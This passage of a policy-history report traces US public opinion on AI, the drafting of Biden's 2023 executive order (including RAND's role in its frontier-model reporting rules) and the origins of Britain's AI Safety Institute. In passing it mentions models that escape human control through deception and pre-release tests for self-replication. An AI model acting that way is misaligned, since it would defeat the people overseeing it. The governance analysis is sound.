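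Several other series continue to 2025 or 2026. The opinion figures in the table come from the Pew Research Center (2026), which has asked American adults the same question since 2021. Tanglis and O'Grady, writing for the consumer group Public Citizen, counted lobbyists from federal disclosure forms. Their totals include lobbying on data centres and self-driving vehicles, although 90% of the lobbyists they counted in 2025 mentioned AI. The witness counts come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compilation of AI statistics by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI).

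| Measure (United States) | 2022 | 2023 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% | 52% | 52% (June 2026) |
| Witnesses at congressional hearings on AI | 18 | 131 | 102 (2025) |
| Federal lobbyists working on AI issues | 1,332 | 2,210 | 3,570 (2025) |
| Organisations lobbying on AI issues | 304 | 594 | 1,024 (2025) |

Mentions of AI in legislatures around the world rose from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024*. Members of the US Congress proposed 181 AI bills in 2023, up from 88 in 2022. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* uses a new method to count mentions and gives 1,557 for 2023 and 1,889 for 2024, so legislators' attention was still rising two years after ChatGPT.

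None of these measures has returned to its 2022 level. Concern in Pew's surveys has stayed between 50% and 52% since August 2023, while the share of people more excited than concerned has slowly fallen to 9%. Kingdon's policy windows are short because attention usually fades. Attention to AI lasted for years, which gave advocates far more time to get a proposal adopted than campaigners have after an oil spill.

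States also passed far more new AI laws than the roughly 14 to 27 that the earlier trend pointed to by the end of 2024. Stanford HAI counted 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024. Its definition is broader, covering any enacted bill that contains the words "artificial intelligence", but by the same definition it counted fewer than 10 in 2020. Most of the growth came from laws on matters such as faked images and elections, and advocates of frontier-model rules had little to do with those laws.

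### When fear of catastrophe took hold

Pew's surveys found almost no change in Americans' concern about AI just after ChatGPT's launch, but a large rise by the following summer. In November 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited about AI. Between 12 and 18 December 2022, about two weeks after the launch, the figure was 38%, a difference well within the margin of error. By early August 2023 it was 52%.

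However, the December survey probably came too soon to capture ChatGPT's full effect. Online news sites did not start covering the chatbot heavily until January and February 2023, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The whole rise could have happened by the end of February, before GPT-4 and the letters, or after them. The survey question was about AI in daily life, which covers worries about jobs and privacy as well as extinction.

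Rauchfleisch and colleagues analysed 3.8 million Twitter posts about ChatGPT, written by 1.6 million users in 117 countries between its launch and 1 February 2023. They estimated each user's occupation and country and classified each post's attitude to the chatbot. People in jobs that involve programming or mathematics tended to post early and favourably, while people whose jobs centre on writing joined later and were more sceptical. The early enthusiasts kept their opinions, and the discussion became more critical mainly because the sceptics joined. This pattern suggests that the sceptics worried about losing work, but Twitter users are not representative of the public, and the study measured attitudes to ChatGPT rather than beliefs about AI catastrophe.

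News coverage of AI mentioned danger more often after ChatGPT's launch. Ryazanov and colleagues used software to label words and phrases by the kind of situation they describe, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% before the launch to 44.8% after it. Two readers also coded 400 sentences containing such labels, and judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones.

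The researchers attribute much of this shift to specific abuses such as fraud, and some to vague references to "AI risks", whose share roughly doubled to about 30% of the danger-related sentences. But their later period runs to 31 May 2023 and includes all seven events in the chronology, so comparing the two periods cannot show whether the launch or the letters caused the change.

*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) covers a smaller sample from Sweden in more detail. It classifies 74 newspaper opinion pieces about AI, published up to October 2023, by whether the main argument concerned short-term risks such as bias and job losses, long-term or existential risks, or no risk. After ChatGPT's launch, pieces on short-term risk increased most, while those on long-term risk rose only modestly.

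Only 11 of the 74 pieces were about long-term risk, and one mathematician wrote four of them. No politician or NGO representative wrote any of the 11. One of them accused AI companies of playing Russian roulette and called ChatGPT a small step from human-level AI. It appeared on 18 February 2023, more than a month before the pause letter. So a few academics had linked ChatGPT to extinction before either GPT-4 or the campaign.

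Arguments that AI poses an existential risk were much older than ChatGPT. A June 2023 search of English-language news, reported in a University of Nottingham blog post, found more than 2,000 articles on AI and existential risk since 2005, with a marked increase from about 2017. ChatGPT gave these arguments a much larger audience, but the most prominent warnings about extinction came months later, between March and June 2023.

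The most likely sequence is therefore curiosity in December, growing worry about jobs, cheating and fraud in January and February, and widespread discussion of catastrophe from March. The evidence for this is partial, because none of these studies measured fear of extinction month by month. The data also can't separate the effects of GPT-4, the pause letter and the first reports about the letter, which all came within about two weeks of one another.

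### Officials who cited the letters

On 17 April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act answered the pause letter with an open letter. They found some of the pause letter's statements alarmist but shared its central concern. They promised rules for the models behind systems such as ChatGPT, and asked Biden and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, to call a summit. Parliament included such rules in its redraft of the act that June. But its negotiators had been discussing general-purpose models before the pause letter appeared, so the pause letter did not start that work, though it could have strengthened it.

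The extinction statement drew comments from more senior politicians. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said at the end of May that the government was looking "very carefully" at such warnings, and a week later he announced an international AI summit. On 12 June the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, cited experts who had compared the threat from AI to nuclear war, and supported the idea of an international AI agency. In October he appointed an advisory body on AI. Von der Leyen read out the extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September and proposed a global panel of experts modelled on the UN's climate panel.

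These quotations show that the statement reached the top of several governments, but they are weaker evidence that it changed what those governments did. Sunak had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, six days before the statement came out, and his office had already mentioned existential threats in its account of the meeting. His interest could plausibly have come from direct contact with company leaders. Biden's briefings on AI had also begun before the statement.

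Lieu's record points to ChatGPT as an independent cause. In January 2023, two months before the pause letter, he introduced a resolution on AI that ChatGPT had written, and argued in *The New York Times* for a federal agency to regulate the technology. He was therefore already concerned about AI when he signed the extinction statement in May. In June he proposed a national commission on AI.

Altman's proposal had a more direct follow-up in Congress, where Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a framework in September 2023 that included licences for developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. Congress never enacted it, and no government imposed the pause that the March letter had demanded. Officials may have found the May statement easier to quote because its signatories asked only that AI risk be treated as a priority and did not propose a policy.

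### Did the shock mainly strengthen large technology companies?

Khanal and colleagues argue that ChatGPT's launch further concentrated power in large technology companies. In a research poster, they describe how these companies act in each of Kingdon's streams. In the problem stream, the companies influence which problems people notice by hiring leading researchers, funding academic work and controlling platforms and advertising that news organisations depend on. In the policy stream, their ownership of digital infrastructure makes solutions that use their products look cheaper and more practical. In the politics stream, they pay lobbyists, support politicians and exchange staff with governments. According to DataEthics.eu's *Big Tech Is Still Pulling the Strings in Politics*, Khanal and colleagues also argue that generative AI extends this influence because companies that used to rank other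 people's content can now produce it too.

According to Tanglis and O'Grady, the number of AI lobbyists was flat from 2020 to 2022 and rose by two-thirds in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the lobbyists that clients hired on AI in 2025. An earlier Public Citizen count, which used a slightly different method, put industry's share at 85% in 2023, so companies greatly increased their lobbying without clearly increasing their share of it. Software and services companies hired fewer than a third of the AI lobbyists in 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce hired the most, and banks, hospitals and manufacturers also lobbied. Much of the growth therefore came from businesses that use AI or worry about it, rather than from a few technology giants.

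Congressional hearings are a more direct test. If the shock had quickly given companies a larger role, their share of witnesses should have risen in 2023.

| Share of witnesses at AI hearings | 2021–22 | 2023–24 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 28% | 27% | 37% |
| Academia | 19% | 25% | 15% |
| Government | 25% | 15% | 10% |
| Other, including civil society | 28% | 33% | 38% |

Industry's share of witnesses did not rise until 2025, according to Stanford HAI. By then Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress, and the change of party may explain the increase better than ChatGPT. The number of company witnesses rose sharply from 2022 to 2023, but so did the numbers of academics and campaigners. Witness counts also don't measure influence, and one appearance by Altman probably mattered more than a dozen by less famous people.

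Companies have also lost important fights. According to TechCentral.ie, the industry's top legislative priority, a ban on state AI laws, failed twice in Congress. This fits with Baumgartner and colleagues, who found that money poorly predicts lobbying success. Araz Taeihagh, one of Khanal's coauthors, accepted part of this objection in *Big Tech Doesn't Just Build the Tools. It Shapes the Rules* (National University of Singapore, 2026), saying that states are far from passive and that public backlash can still block companies.

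The argument is strongest on the influence companies gained by owning the technology. Officials who wanted to understand or test frontier models needed the cooperation of a handful of firms. In 2023 this helped safety advocates, because the heads of those firms were publicly asking for regulation. Their position later changed. Axios contrasts Altman's early support in Washington for broad AI regulation with OpenAI's more recent lobbying to avoid it. Whether the companies' greater power helped or hindered safety rules therefore depended on what they wanted at the time.

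### Could ChatGPT have made AI look safe?

Millions of people used ChatGPT for homework, code and emails, and no catastrophe followed. They could reasonably have concluded that AI was useful and that its makers had it under control. On this view, the launch drew attention to AI, but advocates and worried scientists had to persuade people to see the chatbot as a warning about far more powerful systems.

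The enthusiasm among early Twitter users supports this reading, and so does British policy. The government's white paper of 29 March 2023, published four months after ChatGPT's release, largely kept to the July 2022 plan of relying on existing regulators. Within weeks Sunak was talking about existential risk. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) attributes Britain's change of approach to a sense of crisis and to the presentation of AI as a threat to humanity. ChatGPT alone had not been enough to change the policy. But GPT-4, Hinton's warning and the companies' own statements came in the same spring as the letters, so the British case does not show how much advocacy contributed.

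Plenty of alarm also arose without the safety movement. Roose's conversation with Bing frightened readers, and writers feared for their jobs. At the end of March, Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT over its handling of personal data and its lack of age checks. On their own, though, these concerns supported rules on privacy, fraud, copyright and employment. They gave officials little reason to test whether models could help make biological weapons or escape human control.

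Without the organised campaigns of 2023, most of the rise in general concern about AI that Pew recorded would probably still have happened. Hinton would probably still have left Google and spoken out, and Altman would still have testified. They would have put the risk of extinction on the front pages, perhaps a little later. The largest loss would have been the joint statement, a single sentence signed by rival chief executives and leading scientists, which a prime minister or a Commission president could cite without judging the technical argument.

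## The US executive order of October 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT. Among other things, the order created the first legal duty for American companies to tell the government about their most powerful AI models. Biden issued the order mainly because of what he had seen AI do, but the wording of the duty closely follows a proposal that the head of RAND, a large research organisation, had put to the Senate in April.

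### What frontier developers had to report

The duty is in section 4.2 of the order, which relies on the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence. The official text in the Federal Register (2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The reports had to cover:

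- current and planned training, including how the company protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done in response.

Until NIST published guidance on testing, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run for four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not require them to run these tests.

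The order defines a dual-use foundation model as a broadly applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health (the definition is also in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, 2023). Its three examples are models that help non-experts make weapons, models that automate cyberattacks, and models that escape human control through deception. The last is a central worry of AI safety research and does not appear in the Blueprint of 2022.

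Nobody can be sure before training what a model will be able to do, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report its location and total computing power. At its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days, but real training runs take longer because chips never work at full capacity.

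These rules were narrower than Biden made them sound. In the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2023), he said companies would have to prove their most powerful systems were safe before anyone could use them, and would share independent test results. But Section 4 gave the government no power to block a model's release, and companies could report their own tests.

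### The rest of the order

Section 4 takes up about eight of the order's 36 pages in the Federal Register, and the reporting rules for developers and cluster owners take up less than one. The first of the order's eight principles is safety and security. The others concern innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and international leadership. Under these, Biden told agencies to give landlords and federal contractors guidance on avoiding discrimination, to study the effect of AI on jobs, and to make visas easier to get for foreign AI specialists. Most of the order gave instructions to agencies, and it placed few direct duties on companies.

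Much of this wider content came from the Blueprint and from groups that campaign on AI's present harms. Boak and O'Brien (2023) report in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* that labour and civil-rights groups put significant pressure on the White House, and that the American Civil Liberties Union was among those that met officials. These groups were not campaigning for safety rules on frontier models, so the order would still have had most of these pages without any safety advocacy.

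### How Biden came to act

Some work on executive action may have started before the alarm over AI in 2023. *How Washington is taking on AI*, in the newsletter Wake Up To Politics, relays a report that Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, began crafting an order after a technology bill collapsed in Congress in 2022. In February 2023 Biden signed an order on racial equity that also told agencies to root out bias in their use of AI. In April the Center for American Progress's *The Needed Executive Actions to Address the Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argued that the country could not repeat the self-regulation of the social media era. The think tank is close to the Democratic Party and was not part of the AI safety movement, though its report cited warnings of catastrophe from researchers and company executives.

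Biden's own interest dates mainly from that April, when Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, showed him ChatGPT. According to a 2024 profile, *Arati Prabhakar*, they asked the chatbot about an obscure legal case that Biden knew, then had it explain the case to a six-year-old, write a legal brief and compose a song. The profile suggests that the executive order might not have happened without this demonstration. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) reports that aides also showed the president fake videos of himself and an AI-generated picture of his dog, Commander.

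In May Biden dropped in on a White House meeting with the heads of leading AI companies and told them that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". By 20 June, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023), senior officials were meeting two or three times a week about AI, and chief of staff Jeff Zients's office was preparing federal actions. The administration also wanted commitments from the companies.

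Reed later told Boak and O'Brien that the president "was as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Reed cited the fake images, some bad AI poetry, and software that can imitate a person's voice from three seconds of recording. Biden worried that criminals would use cloned voices to swindle older Americans. Reed also mentioned watching *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* with the president at Camp David. He said the film, whose villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine, gave Biden plenty more to worry about.

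The film cannot have prompted the order, because it premiered on 12 July (Hagy and Jones, 2023, *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order*) and Zients's office was already preparing federal actions in June. The fake images and cloned voices are more plausible causes. They came early enough and match Section 4.5, which requires the Commerce Department to develop guidance on labelling AI-generated content. But a fear of phone scams does not obviously explain why the order asks for the location of computing clusters. Reed and Zients were also promoting the order when they gave these accounts, and stories about a curious president suited that purpose better than ones about outside drafters.

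### Tristan Harris and Barack Obama

Advocates did reach Biden in person. On 20 June he met a group of experts in San Francisco, and the American Presidency Project (2023), an archive of presidential documents, lists eight outside guests. They included Joy Buolamwini, who campaigns against algorithmic discrimination, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Jennifer Doudna. Tristan Harris was the guest closest to the safety movement. He co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that had previously worked mostly on the harms of social media.

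Harris had given a talk in March about the risk that humans would go extinct because they could not control AI. With Biden, he focused on "truth, trust and democracy", as he explained in an NPR interview, KALW's *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence* (2023). The San Francisco meeting did not deal with specific regulations, but Harris said he was also discussing proposals with administration officials. The one he described would have made companies liable for harm their models caused, but the order created no such liability. Harris may well have strengthened Biden's existing concern about fake media, but section 4 shows little sign of his proposals.

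Former President Barack Obama had more access. He and Biden talked about AI in June, and he then met company heads, campaigners, academics and congressional leaders. According to Landers and Barr's headline, he helped draft the order, but their sources mostly describe advice and persuasion. The Blaze, relaying NBC News, reports that Obama kept in touch with Zients, Reed and Jake Sullivan, and helped prepare for companies to make voluntary commitments. His interest in AI was much older than the campaigns of 2023, as his White House had published a report on it in 2016. He would probably have become involved without those campaigns, and his involvement made an order more likely.

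### The companies' commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have internal and external testers examine new models before release, to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect unreleased model weights. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, to let outsiders report flaws, to publish their models' capabilities and limits, to study risks to society, and to apply AI to problems such as disease and climate change. The promises covered models more powerful than those already on the market. Eight more companies joined in September.

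Section 4.2 overlaps a lot with this list. The companies had agreed to focus their tests particularly on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication. The order called for test results on biological weapons, software flaws and self-replication, and for details of how companies protected their weights. The overlap helps explain why the companies put up little resistance to the order. Keegan (2023) wrote in *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* that some executives had "practically begged for regulation".

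The commitments contained no legal duty to report to the government, no compute threshold and no register of computing clusters, so the drafters needed another source for these parts of section 4.

Advocates also deserve some credit for the commitments themselves. Self-replication is an unusual thing to test for in a commercial product, and the Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 for it before its release in March. But several of the seven companies employed people who already took such risks seriously, so the July list would probably have looked much the same even without the 2023 campaigns.

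### RAND's proposal of April 2023

RAND runs four research centres for the US government and has advised it on national security for 75 years. Its president in 2023, Jason Matheny, was the founding director of CSET and had left the Biden White House in 2022. On 19 April, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) recommended to a Senate subcommittee that the government use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models.

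Six months later, section 4.2 used the same law for the same three purposes. The dates therefore pass the hoop test, and the match is stronger evidence than a shared concern about AI safety would be, because the proposal combined a specific legal power with specific reporting requirements. Other groups had asked for parts of it. The pause letter in March, for example, had called for tracking large stocks of computing power but did not mention the Defense Production Act.

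Officials seem to have kept the structure of Matheny's proposal but raised its limits. Matheny suggested that companies report clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips. The order's limit of 10^20 operations per second corresponds to roughly 25,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, so it exempted all but the largest clusters. For training runs, Matheny proposed a threshold of 10^27 "bit operations", a different unit from the order's. If an operation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations, this equals about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations, a little over half the order's threshold.

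Jeff Alstott, a RAND colleague who had also worked in the Biden White House, used the figure of 10^26 in later Senate testimony, in September. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) suggested it as the threshold for security rules and said it was several times more compute than any AI system had used. The reporting duty therefore applied at first only to models that companies were still building or planning. It is unclear whether RAND gave the White House this number or Alstott repeated one that officials were already considering. Researchers outside RAND were also discussing compute thresholds that summer.

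### Who wrote section 4?

Politico reported in December 2023 that a senior information scientist at RAND, evidently Alstott, and several colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. Senator Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, repeated the report in a letter to Matheny in September 2024. According to the letter, Matheny acknowledged days before Biden signed the order that RAND had helped with the drafting, while a RAND spokesperson later described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) quotes another part of RAND's reply, which described its job as conducting research and analysis and then sharing it.

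Cruz opposed the order, and his letter presents it as part of a plan to censor Americans and accuses RAND of an "outsized role". He had good reason to make that role look large, just as RAND had reason to make it look small. Both sides agree that RAND made recommendations that reached the text, and even RAND's modest description supports a stronger causal claim than it may seem to. According to Liberty Nation, a conservative site, an AI researcher interviewed by Politico made this point. The researcher argued that RAND would have been giving technical help if it had only put the administration's own priorities into legal language, but that it became an "influence operation" by being the first to recommend key provisions.

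Neither RAND nor the White House has published the drafts. A dated RAND draft with the wording of section 4.2 would be conclusive evidence that RAND shaped the reporting rules. The available evidence consists of Matheny's testimony, Politico's reporting and RAND's partial confirmation, which together make it very likely that RAND did.

RAND counts as an advocate here partly because of its funding. Open Philanthropy, which had paid for most of CSET, gave RAND $16 million in 2023. The first $5.5 million went to a training programme in technology policy and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation*. The other $10.5 million came in October 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* (2023), too late to have paid for much of the work of drafting the order. Matheny could spend both gifts at his discretion, and neither gift's description mentions an executive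 order.

The people involved probably mattered more than the money. Matheny and Alstott had worked in the White House, and Ben Buchanan, whom Matheny had recruited from CSET, was still working on AI there. As with the chip controls, a small network of specialists had a detailed proposal ready and former colleagues in government who could use it.

### Cruz's claim about the six recommendations

Cruz also wrote that the order "captures all six" of the policy recommendations in Alstott's testimony. The table compares the recommendations with the text of section 4 of the order.

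| Alstott's recommendation, 19 September 2023 | What the order did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of large clusters report them, secure them and check the identity of customers who run very large computations | Required reports on clusters; proposed customer checks only for foreign users of American cloud services | Partial |
| Developers of models above 10^26 operations keep them secure against theft | Used the same threshold but required companies only to report their security measures | Partial |
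| Independent assessors review frontier models before, during and after training, and unsafe models can be held back | Required companies to report their own test results; gave no power to hold back a model | Weak |
| Companies and government get a legal safe harbour for sharing safety problems | Nothing in section 4 | None |
| Gene-synthesis companies and makers of synthesis devices must check who their customers are | Encouraged customer screening and tied federal research funding to it | Partial |
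| Companies must screen synthetic genetic material above a set length for dangerous sequences | Encouraged screening and tied federal research funding to it; set no length | Partial |

The order covered the subjects of five of the six recommendations but adopted none in full. It left out the strongest, a review like the one the Federal Aviation Administration carries out before rocket launches. Cruz's claim is wrong if "captures" means that the order did what Alstott had asked.

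Even a perfect match would have been weak evidence that the testimony influenced the order. Alstott spoke only 41 days before the signing, when RAND may already have been sending drafts to the White House. If so, the two would be similar because the same people worked on both. Alstott noted that his testimony built on Matheny's earlier appearances before Congress. Matheny's statement in April, which Cruz did not cite, is much better evidence because it came before most of the known work on the order.

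### The order without safety advocacy

The next table estimates how likely Biden would have been to sign each main part of section 4 without safety advocacy, based on whether that part had another likely source. The likelihoods are rough judgements. They assume that ChatGPT would still have been released, the companies would still have made their commitments, and Biden himself would still have been alarmed.

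| Part of the order | Likely source other than safety advocates | Chance of inclusion without them |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for AI-generated content | Biden's concern about fakes; July commitments | 95% |
| Federal guidelines for testing models | NIST's existing framework; July commitments | 90% |
| Identity checks on foreign cloud customers | A Trump order of January 2021 on foreign hackers | 60% |
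| Screening of gene synthesis | Existing government guidance | 50% |
| Compulsory reports on frontier models' safety tests | July commitments, which promised to share information | 30% |
| Compulsory reports on training runs and clusters, with a compute threshold | None as specific as RAND's proposal | 15% |

Very little of this came from the Blueprint, which did not cover model weights or computing clusters. An order that only extended the Blueprint would have dealt with discrimination, privacy and the government's own use of AI. The July commitments covered red-team tests and the security of model weights, but as promises that companies could interpret for themselves.

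The 30% for compulsory safety reports could be too low. The companies had already agreed to share information, Altman had asked Congress for a licensing agency, and presidents often use the Defense Production Act, so White House lawyers might have thought of using the Act to require reports even without RAND's help. The 30% could also be too high, because the White House already had a public success in the July commitments and could have left them voluntary.

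The gene synthesis provision is also hard to attribute to either advocates or events. Biosecurity specialists had wanted better screening for years before ChatGPT, and Open Philanthropy funded some of them too. AI gave officials a new reason to act on an old proposal, which broadly fits Kingdon's account of policy windows.

### Did the order make legislation harder?

Biden may have made a lasting law less likely by acting alone. The order let members of Congress feel that the government had dealt with the problem, and it tied the reporting rules to one president in the year before an election. Republicans who might have supported tests for dangerous models now had a Biden policy to oppose. In his letter, for example, Cruz described the reporting of safety tests as a way to enforce "woke" standards, although the tests named in section 4.2 concern matters such as biological weapons and software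 flaws. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order.

Congress was not close to passing anything. Technology bills had failed in 2022, and by October 2023 the licensing framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had not led to a vote. Wake Up To Politics describes Biden as stepping into a gap that Congress had left, as presidents usually do. At the signing of the order, Biden told the audience twice that Congress still had to act, and he planned to meet Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and a bipartisan group of senators the next day.

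The reply is stronger on whether a law would have passed. Most of the issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed ended without any change in policy, and a divided Congress in its first year of serious debate about AI was unlikely to do better. The objection is stronger on partisanship, because safety testing had supporters in both parties in 2023 and the order gave Republicans a reason to turn against it. However, Republicans would have criticized other parts of the order anyway, especially those on equity and civil rights, and those parts would have been included even without the safety advocates.

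### What safety advocacy changed

Biden would almost certainly (perhaps 90%) have signed some executive order on AI even without organised safety advocacy. Reed was reportedly working on one early, Biden was alarmed by what his own science adviser had shown him, and civil-rights groups, Obama and the companies all wanted the White House to do something.

The timing would not have changed much. Zients recalled Biden saying that the government could not move "at a normal government pace". In August, Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be* (2023) reported Prabhakar's promise that new safeguards would come "fast". Vice President Kamala Harris was due at Britain's AI safety summit two days after the signing, which gave officials a reason to finish by the end of October. The summit had its own causes, and without it the order might have slipped by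 a few months.

Advocates mainly influenced the order's content. RAND's work probably turned a general promise to share safety information into a legal duty that applied above a threshold, and added the requirement to report computing clusters. These rules took up less than a page, but they were the part of the order that treated frontier models as a possible danger to national security and required their developers to disclose what they were building.

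Advocacy did not keep the order in force. Stanford Law School's *The politics of Biden's vast new AI order* cites Daniel Ho, a law professor there, on the federal government's past difficulties in carrying out executive orders on AI. A RAND paper warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn the order and suggested more permanent laws. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports, but it never completed the rule. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The threshold of 10^26 operations survived because legislators in California and New York later wrote it into state law.

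## Britain's summit and the AI safety institutes, 2023 to 2026

In the same week that Biden signed his order, Britain announced a body to test AI models, initially called the AI Safety Institute. Only seven months earlier, Rishi Sunak's government had planned to leave AI to existing regulators. Sunak created the institute without an act of Parliament, so any successor could have closed it, but it has lasted longer than Biden's order and is still operating three years later, under its third prime minister.

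### From light-touch regulation to a summit

| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 March | The government announces a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT |
| 29 March | A white paper leaves AI to existing regulators |
| April | The taskforce receives an initial £100 million |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
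| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes its extinction statement |
| June | Sunak announces a summit and early access to the companies' models; the investor Ian Hogarth becomes chair of the taskforce |
| 10 August | The investor Matt Clifford and the former diplomat Jonathan Black take charge of preparing the summit |
| 1–2 November | Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park; the taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute |

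The government announced the taskforce one day before GPT-4's release and nine days before the pause letter, so neither GPT-4 nor the open letters can explain it. Its original purpose was mainly economic. In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers promised to build "sovereign" national capabilities and spend the money on infrastructure and public services. They also mentioned AI safety, but they planned the first pilot projects for public services.

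By June the government had changed the purpose of the same money. "We have £100m to spend on AI safety", Hogarth wrote in an appeal for researchers, which *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest* passed on to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular in the safety movement. When the government announced Hogarth's appointment, it still spoke of AI's opportunities but now put safety research first. The change took about two months, and the meeting of 24 May fell in the middle of that period.

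The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to that meeting. Sunak recalled the three company heads saying that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a somewhat different account. Two people with knowledge of the meeting said that Sunak raised the risks himself and asked why his visitors had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

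The extinction statement was not published until six days later. Either Sunak had heard about it while the organisers were still collecting signatures, or the two sources merged separate conversations into one. If Sunak did know, the statement influenced him before it was published, and advocates deserve more credit for Britain's turn towards AI safety than the publication date suggests.

On 24 May 2023, according to TIME, Sunak invited the company heads to a summit, before the extinction statement was published. The statement therefore did not produce the plan, although ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) connects the summit's announcement in June with the panic that followed the statement. The statement probably did make it easier to win other governments' support for the summit.

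Sunak kept the white paper's approach. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), the joint statement he and the CEOs issued after the meeting, listed risks up to "existential threats" but also defended that approach as agile. Britain added a testing body to its light-touch policy and placed no new legal duties on developers.

### The bargain over access

At the meeting Sunak also got each company to agree to let British officials test its models before release. TIME describes this as the first such agreement anywhere. In June he announced it as "early or priority access", while a small team in Downing Street was still working out what that meant.

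Officials first asked for the models' weights, but the companies refused to hand over their most valuable property. The officials then found that they could run their tests through an ordinary chat interface, and privately conceded that the request had been a mistake. They still worried that a company watching the tests could adjust its model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests, and the testers agreed not to type in classified information. The testers would, for example, ask about a harmless virus to find out whether a model could help with a dangerous one.

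This access depended on company heads who wanted, or at least accepted, government testing. Campaigners could not have granted it, so the company heads' cooperation was a separate cause of the institute. Their control over access also allowed them to set its terms.

### Who proposed a state body to test models?

Fifteen months before ChatGPT's release, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments test deployed systems for harm, track research and judge how mature particular capabilities were, with some of their own staff doing the work. They argued that technical progress kept surprising governments because they had no systematic information about it. Without monitoring, they predicted, the gap between what companies and officials knew would grow, and surprises would lead to hurried lawmaking. Jess Whittlestone worked at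 Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Jack Clark at Anthropic, so the proposal came jointly from the safety movement and an AI company.

TIME credits Clifford with helping to design the British government's taskforce in spring 2023. Clifford already knew the paper's proposal well, having interviewed both authors about it on a podcast when it was new.

However, Whittlestone and Clark wrote in a footnote to their paper that governments should not seek more access to companies' systems than an ordinary customer could get. But early access to unreleased models became the institute's most distinctive feature. Their suggested pilot projects covered subjects such as biased datasets and industrial robots, and none was a test for biological weapons. The claim that they supplied the institute's design therefore fails the hoop test, though the claim that they supplied the general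 idea of a state testing capacity passes.

Official advisers had reached a similar idea for different reasons. The AI Council, a committee of outside experts, sent ministers a memo on large language models in December 2022, urging them to build national capability quickly. The following April, the AI Council's *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023) called for a "proving ground" to assess models before deployment. This was closer to what Britain eventually built, but testing was one of seven functions on the Council's list, alongside private-sector growth, adoption by public services and open research. The harms it described included bias, false information, monopolies and job losses, but not AI escaping human control.

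Others soon had plans of their own:

- GovAI's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, from a think tank that studies the governance of advanced AI, suggested a voluntary pilot in which companies would report their own evaluations to the government.
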